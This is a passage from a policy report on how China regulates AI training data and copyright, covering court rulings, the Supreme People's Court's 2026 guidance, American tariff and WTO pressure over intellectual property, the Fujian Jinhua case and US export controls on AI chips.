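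The developer then samples the dataset as a whole. People read at least 4,000 randomly chosen items, and at least 96 per cent must be free of 31 listed risks. Software checks at least 10 per cent of the data, and 98 per cent of that must pass. Eight of the 31 risks concern socialist values and national security, nine concern discrimination, and one is infringement of intellectual property.

Sampling of this kind detects prohibited political content much better than copyright violations. A reader can see that a passage calls for Taiwanese independence, but not whether the developer had permission to copy it. Sampling also misses small sources. If a newspaper's archive supplied one item in every 10,000, a sample of 4,000 would include any of it only about a third of the time.

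Developers, including foreign ones, must register to gain access to the Chinese market. Under Article 20 of the Measures, the regulator can have foreign services blocked if they do not meet the rules.

### What the courts have decided

Chinese courts have ruled on AI pictures of fictional characters, but apparently not yet on a company that trained a large model on unlicensed works. In February 2024 the Guangzhou Internet Court held a website operator liable for generating pictures of Ultraman, a Japanese superhero whose Chinese licensee had sued. The court refused to make the operator delete Ultraman from training data, because it had not trained a model and only connected its users to another company's. The court did order it to filter keywords and pay damages of 10,000 yuan, about $1,400. The judges also relied on the Interim Measures to decide what duty of care the operator owed, so the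 Measures can matter in a private lawsuit.

A court in Hangzhou went further that September. Users of an image platform had uploaded Ultraman pictures to train LoRAs, small add-ons that teach an existing model a new subject. The court ordered the platform to delete the infringing pictures and add-ons and to pay 30,000 yuan, about $4,200, because it should have noticed what its users were publishing. But the court would not order the deletion of everything connected with Ultraman. It reasoned that developers train models by analysing works to learn patterns, and that the works are kept only temporarily. It concluded that training can be fair use, provided nobody shows that the developer aimed to use the work's original expression, disrupted its normal use or unreasonably harmed its owner. The appeal court upheld the result in December 2024 but did not review this reasoning, since the licensee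 had appealed on other points.

The Shanghai Intellectual Property Court reached a similar position in April 2026 by narrowing the right of reproduction itself. A user had trained two LoRAs on about twenty pictures of Medusa, a character from the fantasy series *Battle Through the Heavens*, and sold them. The court held that putting pictures into a model infringes only once the model generates something substantially similar, because only then can anyone see the work again. It held the user liable but not the platform hosting the LoRAs, which had screened models before publication and removed these two after a complaint.

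Cai and Qiu warn against applying these judgments too broadly. Users, not the developer of the underlying model, supplied the training pictures, and anyone could compare the outputs with a famous character. A developer that collects millions of books itself, for a model that rarely repeats them, is in a different position. The rulings also do not formally bind other courts. Still, the two courts that discussed training leaned towards the developer, even though the statute seems to give developers no exception.

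### The Supreme People's Court and the plans for reform

On September 7, 2026, China's highest court published its first guidance on AI disputes, *最高法发布《关于依法审理涉人工智能纠纷案件的意见》* (Supreme People's Court, 2026). Under Article 6, developers may generally train on personal information that is already lawfully public, within a reasonable scope and unless the person has refused. They need consent if the use would have a major effect on that person's rights. In *最高法AI新规给大模型训练开了口子*, the intellectual property lawyer You (2026) doubts that this settles much for faces and voices, because the data protection statute treats them as sensitive and requires separate consent. The lawyer therefore expects developers to continue keeping their training data secret.

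The court did not decide how copyright applies to training. *最高法明确涉AI知产纠纷案件审理规则，专家详解* (An, 2026) summarises the commentary that the court's staff published with the opinion. Some of those consulted argued that training resembles human learning, seldom reproduces a work and would become prohibitively expensive if developers had to ask every owner for permission. Others replied that models sometimes do reproduce works or compete with them, that commercial and non-commercial training deserve different treatment, and that the statute does not allow an exception.

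A rule on evidence may matter more in the short run. Liu (2026) reports in *最高法发布首部涉人工智能司法裁判规则文件* that an owner must first show that the model generated the disputed content and that this content is substantially similar to the owner's work. A developer that denies infringement must then produce evidence about its training data and how it trained the model. One researcher whom An interviewed called this the opinion's biggest breakthrough. The rule will help an illustrator whose character appears in the output, but not a novelist whose book improved the model without leaving a recognisable trace. Chambers' *Intellectual Property 2026* (2026) adds that China has no mature, uniform procedure for making developers disclose complete datasets in court.

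Official policy is becoming more permissive. The National Copyright Administration's plan for 2026 to 2030, released on the same day as the court's opinion, aims to develop a fair-use system for training data, according to China Daily's *China unveils copyright plan for 2026-30* (2026). On November 26 the National Data Administration proposed its own rules, reproduced in Jiemian's *国家数据局：推动数据产权制度在人工智能用数领域运用* (2026). The draft supports training on lawfully obtained data and encourages companies to pay for good material. It would also let a company keep its rights in a finished model if the data later turned out to be non-compliant, so long as the company accepted its legal liability and broke no other law. In the United States, some plaintiffs have asked courts to take such rights away.

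China still has no general AI statute. The State Council, China's cabinet, said in May 2026 that it was working on "comprehensive legislation" (Zhang, 2026, *Surge in AI-related court cases fuels calls for China to clarify its laws*).

| Instrument | Does it bind developers? | Position on training |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright Law | Yes | No listed exception |
| Interim Measures | Yes, if they serve the mainland public | Lawful sources, no infringement, a legal ground for personal data |
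| TC260 standard | In practice, if they must register | Source checks, sampling, respect for opt-outs |
| Judgments on LoRAs | Only the parties | Training can be lawful |
| Supreme People's Court opinion | Indirectly, by guiding judges | Public personal data usually allowed, copyright undecided |
| Copyright plan to 2030 | No | Fair-use system intended |
| National Data Administration draft | No | Lawfully obtained data allowed |

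### Censorship and copyright

Some of these rules serve the government's control of public speech, and others protect authors or the people whom the data describes. The state puts far more effort into enforcing the first kind. The law firm Merits & Tree's monthly bulletin, *人工智能月刊* (July 2026), reports that the first phase of the internet regulator's latest campaign dealt with more than 14,000 AI products and removed over 6 million items of illegal information. Those totals do not separate political material from fraud or pornography, or show how many cases involved training data. Prosecutors have also used the criminal law, and the firm's January 2026 bulletin reports that an appeal court that month heard China's first case of an AI service provider sentenced over pornographic content.

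Copyright owners mostly have to sue for themselves. The regulator named infringing training data among the targets of a 2025 campaign, but it does not appear to have identified any developer it punished for this. The use of unlicensed books is difficult to detect, and the known damages are a few thousand dollars, so a Chinese developer has little financial reason to buy licences. By contrast, the regulator can discover a breach of the content rules by asking a chatbot questions, and the provider risks losing the Chinese market, so both *d* and *L* in the compliance condition are high.

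Political rules can still slow a developer down, because filtering removes some text, and testing and registration take time. Their effect on the race depends on how much they reduce a model's capability, whether they benefit authors or the Communist Party, and nobody appears to have measured that reduction. China does have training data rules, then, but copyright appears so far to have cost its developers less than it has cost American ones. No Chinese developer is known to have paid anything close to Anthropic's $1.5 billion.

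### Selective enforcement or a strategic exemption

One way to read this record is that China has rules comparable to those in the West and enforces them when it suits the government. *Copyright Implications* describes the same pattern more favorably as "moderate leniency", meaning that the authorities police what models produce more strictly than the data used to train them. If this is right, the leniency is a policy Beijing could reverse quickly, because Article 7 is already in force and the regulator collects reports on training data.

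The other reading starts from Article 2, which exempts models that are not offered to the public. A military laboratory, or a company that builds a model only for the state, therefore never has to register it. The Copyright Law still applies in principle, but an author would have to find out about the training and then sue. If this exemption matters most, tighter enforcement against Chinese chatbots would do little to restrain the systems that most worry American defence planners. The exemption matters less where the Chinese military adapts commercial models. European and American law make similar allowances for defence.

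Both readings may be correct, for different developers. Refused registrations or penalty decisions that cited copyright would help test the first, especially if they showed whether favoured companies escaped enforcement. A judgment on data that a large Chinese developer collected itself would also help. Military procurement contracts would help test the second by showing whether they require registered models and proof of lawful sources, as would training records that showed whether a laboratory gave its unreleased models data that it withheld from its public ones. Beijing publishes very little of this evidence.

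## American trade pressure on China over intellectual property

Beijing decides how strictly Chinese officials and judges enforce copyright, and the United States has been trying to influence that decision since the 1980s. It has published annual blacklists, threatened tariffs, sued at the WTO and, since 2018, imposed tariffs on most Chinese imports. China's statutes changed a great deal over that period, but enforcement improved later and less evenly, often for reasons that had little to do with American pressure.

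### The American precedent

For its first hundred years, the United States gave almost no copyright protection to foreign authors. The Copyright Act of 1790 covered only citizens and residents and expressly allowed anyone to reprint foreign books, which gave readers cheap British novels and American printers more work. Charles Dickens complained about this on an American tour in 1842, to little effect, and the Senate never ratified a copyright treaty that Britain negotiated in 1853.

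American copyright law changed because of pressure from inside the country. American novelists found that publishers who could print a famous English author for nothing saw little reason to pay an unknown American. The large publishing houses often paid British authors voluntarily and informally agreed not to reprint each other's, but in the 1870s new firms selling very cheap editions ignored that agreement. In 1891 Congress protected foreign authors, provided that their own countries protected Americans. To win over the printing unions, it limited this protection to books typeset by American workers. The economic historian Zorina Khan argues that the country had done fairly well out of piracy until then, and that its law changed as its own literature developed.

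The United States joined the Berne Convention in March 1989, more than a century after European states signed it. Less than three months later, it put China on a list of countries that failed to protect intellectual property.

### Tariff threats in the 1990s

That list came from Special 301, a process Congress created in 1988. Each spring the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR), the agency that negotiates trade deals for the president, must name countries that do not adequately protect American intellectual property. Most go on one of two watch lists, which embarrass a government but carry no penalty. USTR can name the worst offenders "priority foreign countries", and must then normally investigate them under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which allows tariffs and other measures against foreign practices judged unfair.

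The People's Republic of China passed its first copyright statute in 1990. The US Trade Representative thought it too weak, and named China a priority foreign country three times in the next six years. Each time, the United States threatened tariffs, China threatened its own, and the two governments settled at about the deadline.

| Dispute | Chinese goods the US threatened to tax | What China agreed to |
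|---|---|---|
| 1991–92 | $1.5 billion | Join the Berne Convention, allow patents on medicines, protect trade secrets |
| 1994–95 | About $1.1 billion | Raid pirate factories and shops, tighten customs checks |
| 1996 | About $2 billion | Close 15 factories making pirated discs |

The threats worked best on statutes. American officials could read China's new patent law and see whether it covered medicines. Piracy was harder to check, and the 1996 dispute arose because USTR thought China had not carried out the 1995 agreement. The political scientist Andrew Mertha, who studied these disputes from inside China, found that American pressure improved copyright legislation considerably but did much less for enforcement, which fell to local offices with few staff and little power.

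China was also unusually exposed to American pressure in those years, because the American president had to renew China's normal tariff rates annually and China needed American support to join the WTO. It joined in December 2001, after rewriting its patent, copyright and trademark laws to meet the TRIPS agreement. In return, the United States made China's normal tariff rates permanent. The United States also had to take complaints covered by WTO rules to the WTO before imposing tariffs, so it gave up much of the leverage that had produced the earlier agreements.

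### Two cases at the WTO

The United States brought its main TRIPS case against China, known as DS362, in April 2007. The US made three claims. First, Chinese prosecutors could not charge a pirate who had made fewer than 500 copies and stayed under certain limits on sales and profit. The US argued that this let commercial pirates escape by keeping their stocks small. China had halved the threshold from 1,000 copies only days before the US filed. Second, Chinese customs could auction counterfeit goods after removing the false trademark. Third, the Copyright Law did not protect works that censors had banned.

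The panel reported in January 2009. The US lost on the criminal thresholds, the claim that mattered most to its film and music companies. TRIPS requires criminal penalties for piracy "on a commercial scale", and the panel held that this scale depends on what is normal for a given product in a given market. The US had offered press reports and other general material, but not enough evidence about Chinese markets to show that a threshold of 500 copies was too high. The US won its claim on censored works and part of its claim on customs auctions.

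China amended its Copyright Law and customs rules in early 2010, complying on time with every ruling it had lost. The amendments were a small concession. A banned film now had copyright in theory, but the censors could still keep it out of cinemas, and pirates remained as hard to prosecute as before.

The European Union's case, DS611, concerned Chinese court orders that barred foreign patent owners from starting or continuing lawsuits outside China. Courts issued these orders from 2020 in disputes between the owners and companies such as Huawei and Xiaomi, with fines of up to 1 million yuan (about $150,000) a day for disobeying. The patents covered technology that every phone needs to meet standards such as 4G. The disputes were usually about royalties, and an owner who couldn't sue in Germany had to negotiate them on terms acceptable to a Chinese court.

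The EU filed a WTO complaint against China in 2022. A panel rejected most of its case, but in July 2025 arbitrators reversed the central finding. They held that a WTO member must not frustrate the protection that other members give to patents in their own territories, and gave China 90 days to comply. The EU and China had agreed to use arbitration because the WTO's appeals body had stopped working in 2019 as a result of the United States blocking appointments to it.

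If a Chinese court ordered a publisher to drop a lawsuit in Munich over AI training, the award would help the publisher. However, the arbitrators relied partly on provisions about patents, and a copyright case would need its own ruling. The award would not oblige China to restrict training in Shenzhen. WTO law does much more to protect the rules a country applies at home than to give it power over other countries' rules.

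### The 2018 tariffs

By 2017 many American officials had concluded that the WTO was too slow and its rules too narrow. The Congressional Research Service's *Section 301 and China* (2026) says that USTR had won several cases, but that some experts thought the practices at issue were too pervasive to tackle one case at a time. Some of these practices, such as subsidies and limits on foreign investment, fell partly outside WTO rules.

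USTR therefore returned to Section 301. In March 2018 it found that China forced foreign companies to hand over technology, stole trade secrets by hacking, imposed discriminatory terms on technology licences and paid for strategic purchases of American companies. Copyright was a minor part of the complaint. USTR's *Initiation of Section 301 Investigation* (2025) sets out the tariffs that followed:

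| Chinese goods | Annual trade | Extra duty in late 2019 | Extra duty from February 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists 1 and 2 | $50 billion | 25% | 25% |
| List 3 | $200 billion | 25% | 25% |
| List 4A | About $120 billion | 15% | 7.5% |

China retaliated with tariffs on $110 billion of American goods. It could not match the American total because it bought far less from the United States than it sold there.

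In March 2019 China's State Council deleted the licensing rules that the US had called discriminatory, and a new foreign investment law barred officials from forcing companies to transfer technology. The following month the legislature made it easier to prove theft of trade secrets.

### Phase One

In January 2020 the two governments signed the Phase One agreement, which USTR's *United States and China Reach Phase One Trade Agreement* (2019) had called "historic and enforceable". The most useful part of its intellectual property chapter may be a rule of evidence. According to the Congressional Research Service, if the owner of a trade secret shows, for example, that the accused company had access to the secret and used materially the same information, the company must then show that it did not steal it. The Supreme People's Court's 2026 opinion on AI disputes has a similar rule for training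 data.

The agreement also banned forced technology transfer, which China denied practising, and required China to extend drug patents after unreasonable delays in granting them. It did not cover AI training, and the Justice Department's position on fair use would now make it awkward for an American government to ask for a rule that did. USTR could still object to hacked archives or stolen model weights, but it could hardly call a Chinese developer unfair for copying web pages when American developers do the same.

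Neither side had to submit disputes to an outside judge. If the two sides could not settle a complaint within 90 days, either could take "proportionate" action, so the United States could enforce the deal only by threatening more tariffs.

The United States had also given China little relief for signing. At the trade values in the table, the agreement cut duties by about 11 per cent, from $80.5 billion a year in late 2019 (25 per cent of $250 billion plus 15 per cent of $120 billion) to $71.5 billion. Actual collections were lower because trade fell. China also avoided a further round of duties planned for December 2019. In the compliance condition, *L* is what a party loses by refusing, so a tariff that remains after the party complies adds nothing to *L*.

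Purchases were the easiest commitment to check. China promised to buy $200 billion more in American goods and services over 2020 and 2021 than it would have at the 2017 rate. In a notice, USTR puts the total commitment at more than $535 billion and the shortfall at more than $217 billion, or about two-fifths of the total. The pandemic explains part of the shortfall. USTR also alleges in the notice that China broke its promises on intellectual property and technology transfer, but it gives no figures or examples and asks the public for "concrete examples".

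### The inquiry and the tariffs in late 2026

USTR opened a Section 301 inquiry into China's compliance with the Phase One trade deal on October 24, 2025, days before President Trump met Xi Jinping in South Korea. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *U.S. Launches Section 301 Probe of China's Compliance with Phase I Deal* noted a press report that Trump might drop the inquiry as part of a wider bargain, but he did not. In February 2026, Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said it would continue, and China's commerce ministry told Washington not to "shift blame" (Wang, 2026, *China dismisses US remarks on phase-one trade deal*). The law firm Steptoe still described it as ongoing that spring in *USTR Initiates Second Four-Year Review of Section 301 China Technology Transfer Tariffs*. USTR does not appear to have announced a finding by early December.

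The original tariffs have meanwhile gained American supporters. The US Trade Representative began a second four-year review of them in May (USTR, 2026). According to Law360's *USTR Keeps China Tariffs After Industry Push For Extension*, it continued the tariffs on the first $50 billion of goods in October because American businesses had asked it to. A manufacturer that benefits from a tariff on its Chinese competitors has no reason to want it lifted when China improves its patent courts.

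Newer tariffs are based on complaints other than intellectual property. The Supreme Court struck down most of Trump's emergency tariffs in February 2026, and the administration has been using Section 301 to replace them. In July it announced duties of 10 to 12.5 per cent on 60 economies, including China, for failing to keep out goods made with forced labour. *New U.S. tariffs under Section 301 investigations are misguided* (People's Daily Online, 2026) condemned the decision. In November USTR (2026) found that 14 economies had built too much factory capacity. Brown (2026) reports in *Trump prepares new round of tariffs on China, other U.S. trading partners* that most Chinese goods would face a 20 per cent duty on top of the 2018 tariffs, possibly from January. An official told Brown that the rate could reach 40 per cent if talks collapsed or China broke its commitments.

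A trade truce limits how far either side goes. Reuters' *China extends US trade truce by two months* (2026) reports that China will hold back several countermeasures until January 10, 2027, but keep a 10 per cent tariff on American goods. The two governments have also proposed cutting tariffs on $30 billion of goods each way. That plan had not taken effect by late November, but Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. additional tariffs on China, other economies* (2026) quotes a commerce ministry spokesperson as noting that Washington had left those goods out of its latest proposal. Intellectual property is now one item in a much larger negotiation, and either government could give ground on it to gain concessions on goods such as soybeans or magnets.

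### Written law and practice

On paper, Chinese and foreign owners of intellectual property now have strong rights in China. Under amendments passed in 2020, courts can award up to 5 million yuan (about $700,000) in copyright and patent cases without proof of actual loss. The previous limits were 500,000 yuan for copyright and 1 million for patents. For serious and deliberate infringement, courts can multiply proven damages by up to five.

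China also opened specialised intellectual property courts in Beijing, Guangzhou and Shanghai in late 2014, and in 2019 the Supreme People's Court set up a national tribunal for appeals in technical cases. Chinese courts accepted about 450,000 new civil intellectual property cases in 2024, roughly five times as many as in 2013. Owners would be unlikely to bring so many cases if they always lost. The legal scholar Renjun Bian examined patent judgments from 2014 and found that owners won about 80 per cent of the time, and that foreign owners did somewhat better than Chinese ones. This does not prove that judges treated foreign companies equally, because those companies may well have sued only when their case was strong.

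The largest damages awards have grown. In June 2024 the Supreme People's Court awarded the Chinese carmaker Geely about 640 million yuan ($88 million) from WM Motor, a Chinese competitor that had hired away dozens of Geely's engineers and used Geely's trade secrets. Ordinary awards remain far smaller, as in the Ultraman cases.

Foreign businesses have reported progress from a poor start. In the American Chamber of Commerce in China's 2016 survey, about nine in ten respondents said enforcement had improved over five years. But in a 2019 CNBC survey, 7 of 23 finance chiefs at large North American companies said Chinese firms had stolen from them in the past decade. The questions differ and the second sample is tiny. Both answers could be true, since better courts help a company that knows what was taken and can prove it, but a hacked company often lacks both the knowledge and the proof.

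The use of unlicensed software in China appears to have fallen slowly. The software industry's trade group, BSA, estimated that unlicensed copies made up about 90 per cent of the software installed on Chinese computers in 2004 and 66 per cent in 2017, 25 years after China promised to protect software in the 1992 agreement. BSA has an interest in high figures, and critics dispute its methods, but the downward trend is believable.

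### Foreign pressure or Chinese rightsholders

Foreign pressure clearly explains some reforms. China allowed patents on medicines in 1993, even though its own drug companies mostly made copies and stood to lose. The State Council deleted the licensing rules in 2019 after the US attacked them in its Section 301 findings and at the WTO. In both cases Washington objected to specific legal provisions, and Beijing could satisfy it by changing them.

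The other explanation, which fits America in 1891, is that a country protects foreigners' rights once enough of its own people have similar rights to defend. By 2019 Chinese applicants were filing more international patent applications than Americans. Subsidies inflated the number, but Huawei's patents are valuable, and the company reported $560 million in licensing income for 2022. The timing of several reforms also fits this explanation better. China opened its specialised courts more than three years before the tariffs. The draft patent amendment it published in 2015 already contained the 5 million yuan ceiling, so American pressure may have sped up that change but did not originate it.

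The music industry illustrates the domestic explanation. Foreign record companies had complained about Chinese piracy for two decades when Tencent, which runs China's largest music services, began buying exclusive licences and suing competitors that streamed the same songs without paying. In July 2015 the National Copyright Administration ordered all services to remove unlicensed music, and they took down more than 2.2 million tracks within weeks. The campaign suited Tencent, but foreign labels also gained a great deal from it, and by 2022 China was the world's fifth-largest market for recorded music.

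Domestic interests can also favour weaker protection. China's legal system had become much better at handling patents by the time of the court orders in DS611, but those orders helped Chinese phone makers pay less for patents owned by others. China still pays foreigners several times as much for the use of intellectual property as it earns from them. So neither explanation is enough alone. Pressure has been effective at changing statutes, while Chinese owners of intellectual property have done more to get those statutes enforced in court.

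China seems unlikely to enforce copyright strictly against AI developers soon, because its leading technology companies need training data and its government wants them to succeed. Novelists, film studios and the companies that license characters such as Ultraman have an interest in stricter enforcement, but some of the largest copyright owners, including Tencent, also build models. Such a company might want to stop competitors from using its catalogue while remaining free to use theirs, or it might decide that cheap data is worth more than licence fees. If owners without AI businesses grow stronger, or developers start selling their own datasets on a large scale, China could tighten enforcement without foreign pressure.

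### Chinese retaliation

Tariffs hurt the country that imposes them as well as its target, and China has become better at increasing the harm to the United States. In 2018 it retaliated mostly with tariffs. It has since created lists and licensing rules resembling the American ones, and in March 2026 it opened two trade barrier investigations much like those under Section 301. Xinhua's *China extends trade barrier probes into U.S. actions to Dec. 27* (2026) reports that they cover, among other things, American limits on high-tech exports and investment.

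Rare earths are China's strongest tool. These metals go into the magnets in electric motors, missiles and hard drives, and China refines about 90 per cent of the world's supply. In April 2025, in response to new American tariffs, it began requiring export licences for seven of them. Ford had to halt production at a Chicago factory the next month for lack of magnets. The two sides then made a deal in which China sped up licensing and the US lifted restrictions on chip design software.

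In October 2025 Beijing announced a provenance rule aimed at foreign factories. Some goods made abroad would need a Chinese licence if Chinese rare earths accounted for as little as 0.1 per cent of their value. China suspended the rule the following month as part of the truce, before the threshold took effect. *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports the latest extension of that suspension. Washington in turn extended its suspension of a rule that would have applied export controls to affiliates of listed companies, according to *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures* (Ma, 2026).

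China's response was much milder when, on June 8, 2026, the US Defense Department named Alibaba, Baidu, the carmaker BYD and others as companies linked to the Chinese military. Alibaba and Baidu develop leading AI models. From June 30 the department could no longer sign contracts with listed companies, and from June 2027 it may not buy their products through other suppliers. Geopolitechs' *Beijing's Calibrated Response to the 1260H Designations* (2026) argues that the larger cost comes from multinationals avoiding listed firms altogether rather than working out what the law still allows.

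China responded on June 22 by banning exports of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, to ten American companies, including the drone maker Red Cat and the rare earth producer MP Materials. It also barred government bodies from buying the products of 46 other American companies. Associated Press' *China hits back at U.S. sanctions restricting its exports* (2026) reports that the 46 included units of Lockheed Martin, Raytheon and General Dynamics.

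Geopolitechs considers the effect largely symbolic, because the United States has banned arms sales to China since 1989 and few of the 46 had much to lose. The finance ministry also exempted goods that American-owned companies make in China. But it had never used government purchasing against American firms, and many American firms outside defence sell to Chinese schools, hospitals and ministries.

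Such companies are likely to oppose a tariff over training data if they expect to lose customers because of it. The compliance condition depends on a penalty following a proven breach, but a president who needs magnets may decide not to impose one. Beijing has reason to expect this, because Washington has suspended or delayed several measures since 2025. American officials can instead act against single companies, through the Entity List, which restricts exports to named foreign parties, or through the sanctions American politicians have threatened over distillation. This puts less American trade at risk, though the June response shows that Beijing may retaliate even when Washington stops short of sanctions.

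## Export controls on Fujian Jinhua and on advanced chips

Export controls stop a country's companies from buying something they need, whereas tariffs make it harder for them to sell their goods. The US government can aim an export control at a single company, as it did in 2018 with Fujian Jinhua, a Chinese memory-chip maker suspected of profiting from stolen designs. Since 2022 it has restricted the chips available to China's whole AI industry.

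### How a control reaches companies abroad

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, decides which goods, software and technology need an export licence and for which countries. An exporter applies, and officials approve the sale, refuse it or attach conditions. Some applications face a "presumption of denial", meaning officials refuse them unless the exporter gives a strong reason not to.

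BIS also keeps the Entity List of foreign parties. A supplier may need a licence to sell a listed company ordinary goods, such as pumps or solvent, that it could ship freely to an unlisted company in the same country. Officials from several departments decide by majority vote whom to list. They need only reasonable cause, based on specific facts, to believe that a company has acted against American security or foreign policy interests or poses a significant risk of doing so. The company gets no hearing beforehand. It can ask to be removed, but removal takes a unanimous vote.

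American export controls still apply to goods after they leave the country. A German owner of a machine made in California needs an American licence to resell it to a listed company in China. A foreign product usually falls under the rules if American parts make up more than 25 per cent of its value. The foreign direct product rule can cover even a product with no American parts, if its maker used certain American technology or software, or a factory equipped with them. Nearly every advanced chip factory uses American machines, so Washington can claim authority over most of the world's advanced chips. In 2020 BIS applied this rule to the Chinese phone and network company Huawei, and TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer of most of the world's best chips, stopped supplying it that September.

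The legal duty falls on the supplier, who risks a criminal fine of up to $1 million per violation, prison for the people responsible and the loss of its own American supplies. BIS therefore doesn't need power over the foreign target. In the compliance condition, *L* may be close to zero for a Chinese company with no American assets, but it is very large for that company's equipment suppliers.

### The Fujian Jinhua case

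Fujian Jinhua is a state-owned company in south-eastern China, set up to make DRAM, the working memory in computers and phones. Three companies, including Micron of Idaho, dominated the DRAM market. Jinhua had no technology of its own, so it hired United Microelectronics Corporation (UMC), a Taiwanese chipmaker, to develop some.

UMC had never made DRAM either. The Department of Justice's *Taiwan Company Pleads Guilty to Trade Secret Theft in Criminal Case* sets out the facts UMC later admitted. UMC hired three people from Micron's Taiwanese subsidiary, made one of them a senior vice president and put him in charge of negotiating with Jinhua. The other two brought Micron's confidential files with them. When UMC's IT department found Micron material on an engineer's computer, the senior vice president approved two laptops not connected to the company network, so that staff could use the files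 unnoticed. One engineer used a Micron file to adjust the design rules for the new memory. Taiwanese investigators later searched UMC's offices but recovered only one of the laptops. Somebody had hidden the other and wiped its drive. That same month the senior vice president became president of Jinhua.

Micron sued UMC and Jinhua in California in December 2017, claiming that the engineers had taken about 900 files. The two companies sued Micron in China in return. Lawfare recounts that in July 2018 a court in Fujian ordered two Micron subsidiaries to stop making, selling or importing certain products there. Micron thus risked losing sales in China over designs it said were its own.

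An American grand jury indicted UMC, Jinhua and the three engineers in September 2018. On October 30, long before any trial, BIS put Jinhua on the Entity List. The International Trade Compliance Update explains that suppliers then needed a licence to provide Jinhua with anything subject to American rules, and that applications faced a presumption of denial.

Jinhua had about 1,000 staff and a pilot line producing 5,000 usable wafers (the discs from which manufacturers cut chips) a month. On the day of the announcement, engineers from the American equipment maker Applied Materials left, according to Caixin Global's *The Chipmaker Caught in U.S. Assault on China’s Tech Ambitions* (2018). Two other American suppliers, KLA-Tencor and Lam Research, recalled their engineers. UMC dissolved its development team for the project. By early 2019, more than 200 of the roughly 300 engineers it had sent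 to Jinhua had gone home, according to Silicon UK's *Chinese Chip Giant Fujian Jinhua To Cease DRAM Production After US Ban*. The factory was due to stop production by March because its imported materials were running out.

UMC pleaded guilty in October 2020 to one count of stealing trade secrets. It paid a $60 million fine and agreed to help prosecute Jinhua. UMC's shares trade in New York, and it had far more American business to protect than Jinhua did.

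Micron still depended on China. In May 2023 Beijing barred Micron's chips from critical infrastructure, citing cybersecurity. Air Freight News' *Chinese chipmaker cleared in US criminal trade secrets case* says Micron then promised to invest another 4.3 billion yuan (about $600 million) in a Chinese packaging plant and sent its chief executive to visit. In December Micron settled with Jinhua, and each side dropped its claims against the other.

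Two months later, in February 2024, Judge Maxine Chesney acquitted Jinhua after a trial without a jury, ruling that prosecutors had not proved that the company misappropriated Micron's data. UMC's plea had established that a theft took place, but not what Jinhua knew. An AI developer that buys a dataset from a contractor could mount a similar defence.

The listing hurt Jinhua more than a fine would have. Its plant was within months of full production and had cost about $6 billion, while UMC's fine was 1 per cent of that. But China did not give up on DRAM. Another company, CXMT, began selling its own in 2019 and said it had built on technology from Qimonda, a bankrupt German manufacturer. In 2023 the leading association of chip companies warned that Jinhua had joined a network of secret factories that Huawei was assembling.

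### Punishment before proof

The Department of Commerce's *Addition of Fujian Jinhua Integrated Circuit Company, Ltd* (2018) justified the listing by the danger that Jinhua's output posed to American suppliers of memory for military systems, "in light of the likely U.S.-origin technology". A likely U.S. origin was enough for an export control, but a criminal conviction required proof beyond reasonable doubt, so the listing and Jinhua's acquittal do not formally conflict. Still, Jinhua had lost five years of production by the time of the verdict, and an acquittal does not take a company off the list.

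There is a practical case for acting this early. The verdict came 64 months after the listing. A developer that releases a new model every six months would have released ten more in that time, so a penalty imposed at the verdict would have applied to a model nobody used.

The trouble is that punishing on suspicion also weakens the incentive to obey. If an innocent company faces a chance *f* of punishment, obeying reduces its risk only from *d* to *f*, and the compliance condition becomes

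**(d − f) × L > C**

The hypothetical developer must spend €30 million to obey and would lose €200 million if punished. It complied when cheating carried a 25 per cent chance of punishment. But if officials also punish 15 per cent of the innocent, obeying reduces its expected loss from punishment by only (0.25 − 0.15) × 200 = €20 million. That is less than obeying costs, so the developer does better to cheat. A heavier penalty can make up for some false accusations, but if officials are as likely to punish the innocent as the guilty, no penalty gives anyone a reason to obey.

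Jinhua also had no published terms for getting off the list. American officials wanted to stop its production, and they did, which is good evidence that a listing can disable a company. They were not asking Jinhua to license Micron's designs or open its records, so the case is poor evidence that a listing can make a company change its practices.

### Controls on AI chips since 2022

American officials use the chip controls to try to keep Chinese companies, and through them the Chinese military, from training the most capable models. The controls apply whether or not a company has stolen anything. The policy has changed direction several times.

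| Date | What the United States did | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Required licences for the best AI chips and for tools to make advanced chips | Tighter |
| October 2023 | Closed a gap that had let Nvidia sell modified chips to China | Tighter |
| December 2024 | Added controls on memory and tools, and listed 140 entities | Tighter |
| January 2025 | Issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme | Never enforced |
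| April 2025 | Required licences for Nvidia's H20, a chip designed for China | Tighter |
| July 2025 | Let H20 sales resume | Looser |
| January 2026 | Began judging applications for somewhat better chips case by case | Looser |
| April 2026 | Stopped tool shipments to two factories of the chipmaker Hua Hong | Tighter |
| November 2026 | Restricted Chinese use of data centres abroad | Tighter |

The 2022 rule covered chips that both calculated fast and exchanged data quickly with other chips. Nvidia, the American company that designs most AI chips, slowed the data exchange and sold the modified chips in China as the A800 and H800. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) revised the controls to rely mainly on total processing performance (TPP), which is roughly the number of operations a chip performs per second, in trillions, multiplied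 by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. The revised controls covered both modified chips. Nvidia then designed the H20, which calculates slowly but has plenty of fast memory, so it is better at running finished models than at training new ones.

In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for certain chips, including Nvidia's H200. The looser policy capped a product's sales to China and Macau at half its sales to American customers, and required Chinese buyers to screen their own customers to prevent unauthorised remote use.

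The restrictions have affected Chinese developers. DeepSeek's founder said in 2024 that his problem was the chip embargo rather than money, and the *Financial Times* reported in 2025 that the company had tried to train its next model on Huawei's chips, failed and gone back to Nvidia's. Yet DeepSeek had trained its V3 model, which impressed American engineers in December 2024, on only 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips. Scarcity may have encouraged it to use them more efficiently. The controls' full effect on Chinese models can only be estimated, because nobody can observe how the same companies would have done with unlimited chips.

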